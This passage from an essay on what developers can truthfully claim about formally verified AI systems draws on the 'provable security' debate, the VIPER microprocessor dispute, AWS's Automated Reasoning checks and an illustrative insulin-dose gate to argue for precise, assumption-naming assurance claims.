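A count of resolved doubts does not measure how much confidence a guarantee deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of ten known doubts, or defeaters. The notation does not show how serious the tenth is. It could be that the motor sometimes delivers twice the dose the gate orders, in which case resolving the other nine would provide little assurance.

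*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems. According to the paper, the method should help compare safety cases even if it cannot produce an absolute probability that a system is safe. The paper does not settle whether the numbers are worth the effort. The method is not yet common practice. In a study of 19 practitioners that the paper cites, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

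The consistency of T belongs on the developer's list of remaining doubts. The developer can record which theory the proof uses, why mathematicians trust it, and whether a weaker one would do. This entry would take a few lines for the insulin gate and should be longer for the clock.

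## What can a developer truthfully claim about a verified AI system?

A developer's list of remaining doubts is for engineers and assessors. Most hospitals and patients will see only a line in a brochure, whose most important word may be "proved" or "verified". Both words have misled buyers before, even when the theorems behind them were true.

### "Provable security"

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption system. The sender turns a message into a number, squares it, divides by a large public number n and transmits the remainder. Only the recipient knows the two primes whose product is n. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably undo the squaring can also find those primes. Cryptographers came to call systems with such proofs "provably secure".

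The theorem shows that breaking the system is at least as hard as factoring n. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so, as MIRI points out, the theorem does not show that the system is secure.

The definition of security may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon noticed that Rabin's system is weak if an attacker can get the owner to decrypt a number of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77, which is 7 × 11. (A real n has hundreds of digits.)

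1. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the owner the remainder, 23.
2. The owner looks for a number whose square leaves the remainder 23. There are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Suppose the owner returns 45.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker now has one of the secret primes.

If the owner had returned 10 or 67, the attacker would have learned nothing and tried another number. The attack follows the method of Rabin's own proof, which shows how to factor using anything that can decrypt. The theorem was true, but its definition of security did not cover an attacker who could get the owner to decrypt for them. Other attacks have used information that security proofs usually ignore, such as a system's error messages or the power its chip consumes.

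Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that presenting provable security results as theorems and proofs often produces papers that are "confusing and misleading". In February 2012 they announced a "fundamental flaw" in a security proof for HMAC, a common method of detecting whether someone has altered a message. Bernstein (2012), in *The HMAC brawl*, collected the angry reactions. The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell replied that the proof contained no error and simply used the non-uniform model.

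In that model, an attack counts if a suitable program exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. A proof that assumes no such attack on HMAC's main component exists therefore assumes more than a reader might expect. The theorem could be correct, as Lindell said, even if Koblitz and Menezes were right to doubt its practical value.

MIRI's staff try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for similar reasons. The article that reports this also says that a Friendly AI without a correctness proof definitely won't work. That claim is too strong, because the lack of a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

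### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a failure could kill people. Charter Technologies, which had a license to develop software for the chip, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

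Cohn carried out proofs about the VIPER microprocessor at the University of Cambridge, using the proof assistant HOL, and *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains what they covered. The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail, from the instructions a programmer sees down to individual logic gates. Cohn proved that the second level matched the top one, but both levels represented the arithmetic unit by the same symbol, so the proof would have worked whatever that unit did.

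The third level described the arithmetic. Cohn worked out what the design did for each instruction at this level but did not finish comparing the results with the top level. The designers checked the gates against the third level with a form of exhaustive simulation instead of formal proof. The top level also left out resets and memory timeouts, so no proof against it could show that VIPER handled them correctly.

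Cohn found minor errors in the two upper levels. The chips did not have them, probably because the manufacturer had worked from different documents. This was lucky for the users, but an error in the manufacturer's documents could also have reached the chips without affecting the proof.

*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), an independent review commissioned by NASA, found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. Brock and Hunt also noticed that nobody had shown the formal description of addition matched ordinary addition of signed or unsigned numbers. In a foreword, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded that the proof was incomplete but remained confident in the chip because of informal arguments, simulation and tests.

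By then, one customer was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded a Computer Weekly article about the customer, Teknis, which was building a railway signaling system in Australia around VIPER. The ministry replied that the dispute was about the interpretation of words and that "nothing can be described as absolutely fail safe".

In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that the design had no proof. According to an article from The Independent reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for the ministry's legal costs. Charter stopped trading on May 2 and dropped the case, so no court decided what the advertised proof had promised. Hansard (1991) records that later that month a defense minister told Parliament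 that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design and that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical computer system.

*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". This is partly right, since the designers called their checks on the gates proof, while Cohn reserved the word for formal derivations. But the unfinished comparison left a gap in the argument under either meaning, and a buyer could not have learned about the gap from the advertisement.

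### Claims about AI today

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. The tool works in three steps:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a company's leave policy. A language model turns it into formal rules and variables, which the customer can review and test.
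2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables.
3. Logical software works out whether the translated answer follows from the rules.

Only the third step is a proof. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* acknowledges that a result of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is fake, the tool may call the statement valid. The tool also only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block a bad answer.

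According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the tool gives a definite verdict only when its confidence in the translation reaches a threshold the customer sets. Yet AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, a reference page for programmers, defines "valid" to mean that the claims are "definitively true", with "no possible alternative interpretations". A programmer who read only that page would expect more than the tool can deliver.

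The best-known figure for the product comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), which advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". AWS does not define the figure in the announcement, and "up to" makes it a best case. Suppose the tool judges 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the figure means that the tool recognizes 99% of right answers, it marks 891 of them as valid. It could still mark anywhere from none to all of the 100 wrong answers as valid, and a hospital would care most about those errors. AWS contrasts the product with "probabilistic testing" in the same sentence as the figure, although a 99% accuracy figure has to come from some kind of test.

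*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), by researchers at the same company, makes a much more careful claim. It studies how to turn an English rule into a formula that a computer can enforce. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", one candidate formula might demand two kinds of identification, while another might accept any password. A formula is safe to enforce if it is at least as strict as what the rule's writer meant.

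Acar and Goldweber's method collects candidate formulas from a language model and uses a solver to order them from strict to lenient. It then moves toward the lenient end, prompting a language model at each step to check whether the newly permitted cases still satisfy the English rule. They proved, and checked in Lean, that the chosen formula is safe if the language model never wrongly answers yes.

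In Acar and Goldweber's tests, experts judged the method's choice safe in all 20 cases they examined, while a majority vote among the candidates was unsafe in 25% of them. Twenty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. In another 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases that an AI judge had flagged. Their theorem implies that the language model wrongly answered yes in each of those three. These errors violated a condition of the theorem, so the unsafe choices don't contradict it.

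### A full claim for the insulin gate

Cohn wanted every claim of verification to say which features it leaves out, how detailed the models are, and what it assumes about the starting state and normal operation. A developer of a verified AI system should add the axioms, the checker and the exact version of the system. Here is what that could look like for the insulin gate, with invented details:

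| What to name | Entry for the insulin gate |
|---|---|
| Property | The gate never orders more than 10 units of insulin in any four-hour period |
| Version | Gate 2.3, identified by a digital fingerprint of its machine code and settings |
| Environment model | At start-up, the gate's record of the last four hours is correct; the clock gains less than a minute in four hours, and the gate keeps each dose on its list for an extra minute to allow for this |
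| Axioms | Lean's logic with its three standard axioms, which the developer assumes to be consistent |
| Checker | The official Lean kernel and nanoda, with version numbers and the date of the check; Candle for a second proof in higher-order logic |
| Trusted base | Compiler, runtime, processor, memory and clock; for the insulin actually delivered, also the motor and the wiring that lets only the gate control it |
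| Not verified | The AI model, the glucose sensor, the effect on blood sugar, insulin from other sources, and whether 10 units is the right limit for this patient |
| What voids the claim | Any change to the code, settings or hardware; a restart that loses the dose record; a checker bug that affects the proofs |

The claim should include the system's settings because a wrong setting can do as much harm as wrong code. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes how a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company had validated its code months earlier, and this release contained only data. Similarly, if a technician changes the gate's limit from 10 units to 100, the code stays the same and a general proof about "the limit L" still holds, but the patient loses the protection of the 10-unit limit.

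The start-up entry deals with a problem like VIPER's missing resets. A battery change could erase the gate's list of recent doses, which is as dangerous as an upgrade that starts from an empty list. The developer should store the list in memory that survives a battery change, or make the gate wait four hours after a restart. Until then, the developer has to state in the claim that a restart voids it.

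A hospital also needs a version of the claim short enough for a brochure: "A computer-checked proof shows that gate 2.3 never orders more than 10 units of insulin in any four hours, if its hardware and software tools work and its dose record is correct at start-up. The proof does not show that the AI model's doses are right for the patient."

The claim "provably safe" could be false even when the longer claim is true. A patient who receives 6 units for a meal and then doesn't eat it could die without the gate ever exceeding its limit.

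Saying that nothing can be guaranteed is the opposite mistake. The statement is true if a guarantee has to be certain, but it is equally true of a gate whose code omits the comparison with the limit, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between pumps. The ministry's reply about VIPER had the same weakness. Teknis wanted to know what the laboratory had proved, and the ministry told it that no chip is perfect.

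The full claim is also useful because it can turn out to be wrong. If an accurate log shows that the gate ordered 11 units in four hours, engineers can check the listed assumptions to find the one that failed.

### Should the claim mention consistency?

One argument for leaving the consistency assumption out of the leaflet is that nearly all mathematics relies on the same kind of assumption. Engineers use calculus to design bridges without warning drivers that set theory might be inconsistent. In the illustrative error budget for the gate, the logic accounted for about one part in 20,000 of the total doubt, so a leaflet that gave it as much space as the motor would make patients worry about the wrong thing.

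A developer can name the axioms a proof uses in one line, which lets other people check them. An extra axiom exposed Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who distrusts Lean's strong logic can also see whether the developer has a second proof in a weaker logic. Cohn describes a proposal for a standard proof format that would let a second laboratory check a proof by computer without trusting the software that built it. A developer who uses Lean can allow such a check by publishing the exported proof with the claim.

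The assumption is best stated in the technical document, and a brochure can omit it. A few words are enough for a dose limit proved in a well-studied theory, as in the table. The developer has to write more if the property is that something eventually happens, because consistency does not guarantee that such a theorem is true. An unusual logic also needs more explanation. Cohn notes that somebody has to establish the consistency of any special-purpose logic, and decades of experience with set theory may not help.

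### Confidence in fitness for purpose

In a July 2026 keynote for a software engineering conference, Shaw proposed that engineers stop asking whether software is correct and instead state how confident they are that it is fit for its purpose. A specification can misstate the purpose even when everyone agrees on its wording. In one example, a computer controlling a chemical reactor was instructed to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer opened a valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

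Shaw suggests replacing specifications with "credentials", which are records with four parts: an attribute, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. An insulin pump might have these:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin ordered in any four hours | At most 10 units | Very high | Computer-checked proof |
| Time the clock gains in four hours | Less than a minute | High | Laboratory test |
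| Suitable limit for this patient | 10 units | Medium | Doctor's judgment |

In this format, a strong proof can't easily make the doctor's estimate look more reliable than it is. The format also has room for evidence about the AI model, which will be mostly statistical. But "very high" and "medium" are judgments, and a manufacturer could overstate them. If it then advertised only "high confidence that the pump is fit for purpose", a buyer would know even less than before. The source is more valuable than the confidence rating because other people can check it.

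Shaw also argues that language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs, because they are statistical. That is true of claims about the doses the model chooses, but the gate's limit does not depend on the model. A developer can therefore give a firm assurance about the limit and a statistical one about the treatment.

### Safety cases and the law

The full claim belongs in a safety case, an assurance case about a system's safety. A safety case can link each assumption to the conclusions that depend on it. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has a separate symbol for assumptions. If the pump's manufacturer switches to a different clock, an engineer can find and review every conclusion that relied on the old one.

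Writing an assumption down does not make it true, so an assumption like "The dose record is correct at start-up" should come with a test result, the name of the person responsible, and a way to detect failure in use, such as a check that stops the pump from starting if its record is damaged. Without these, the safety case only gives the manufacturer a document to cite after an accident.

The law already requires some of this discipline. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. If the advertisement cites a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that support. By the same reasoning, a company should have a proof before it advertises an AI product as "formally verified", and the proof should cover what an ordinary buyer would take those words to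 mean. For a product like the pump, the European Union's rules on medical devices go further and forbid manufacturers to mislead users about safety or performance, including by failing to mention a likely risk. Even if every theorem about the gate were true, a brochure that promised a "provably safe" pump and left out the danger of a missed meal would be hard to defend under that rule.
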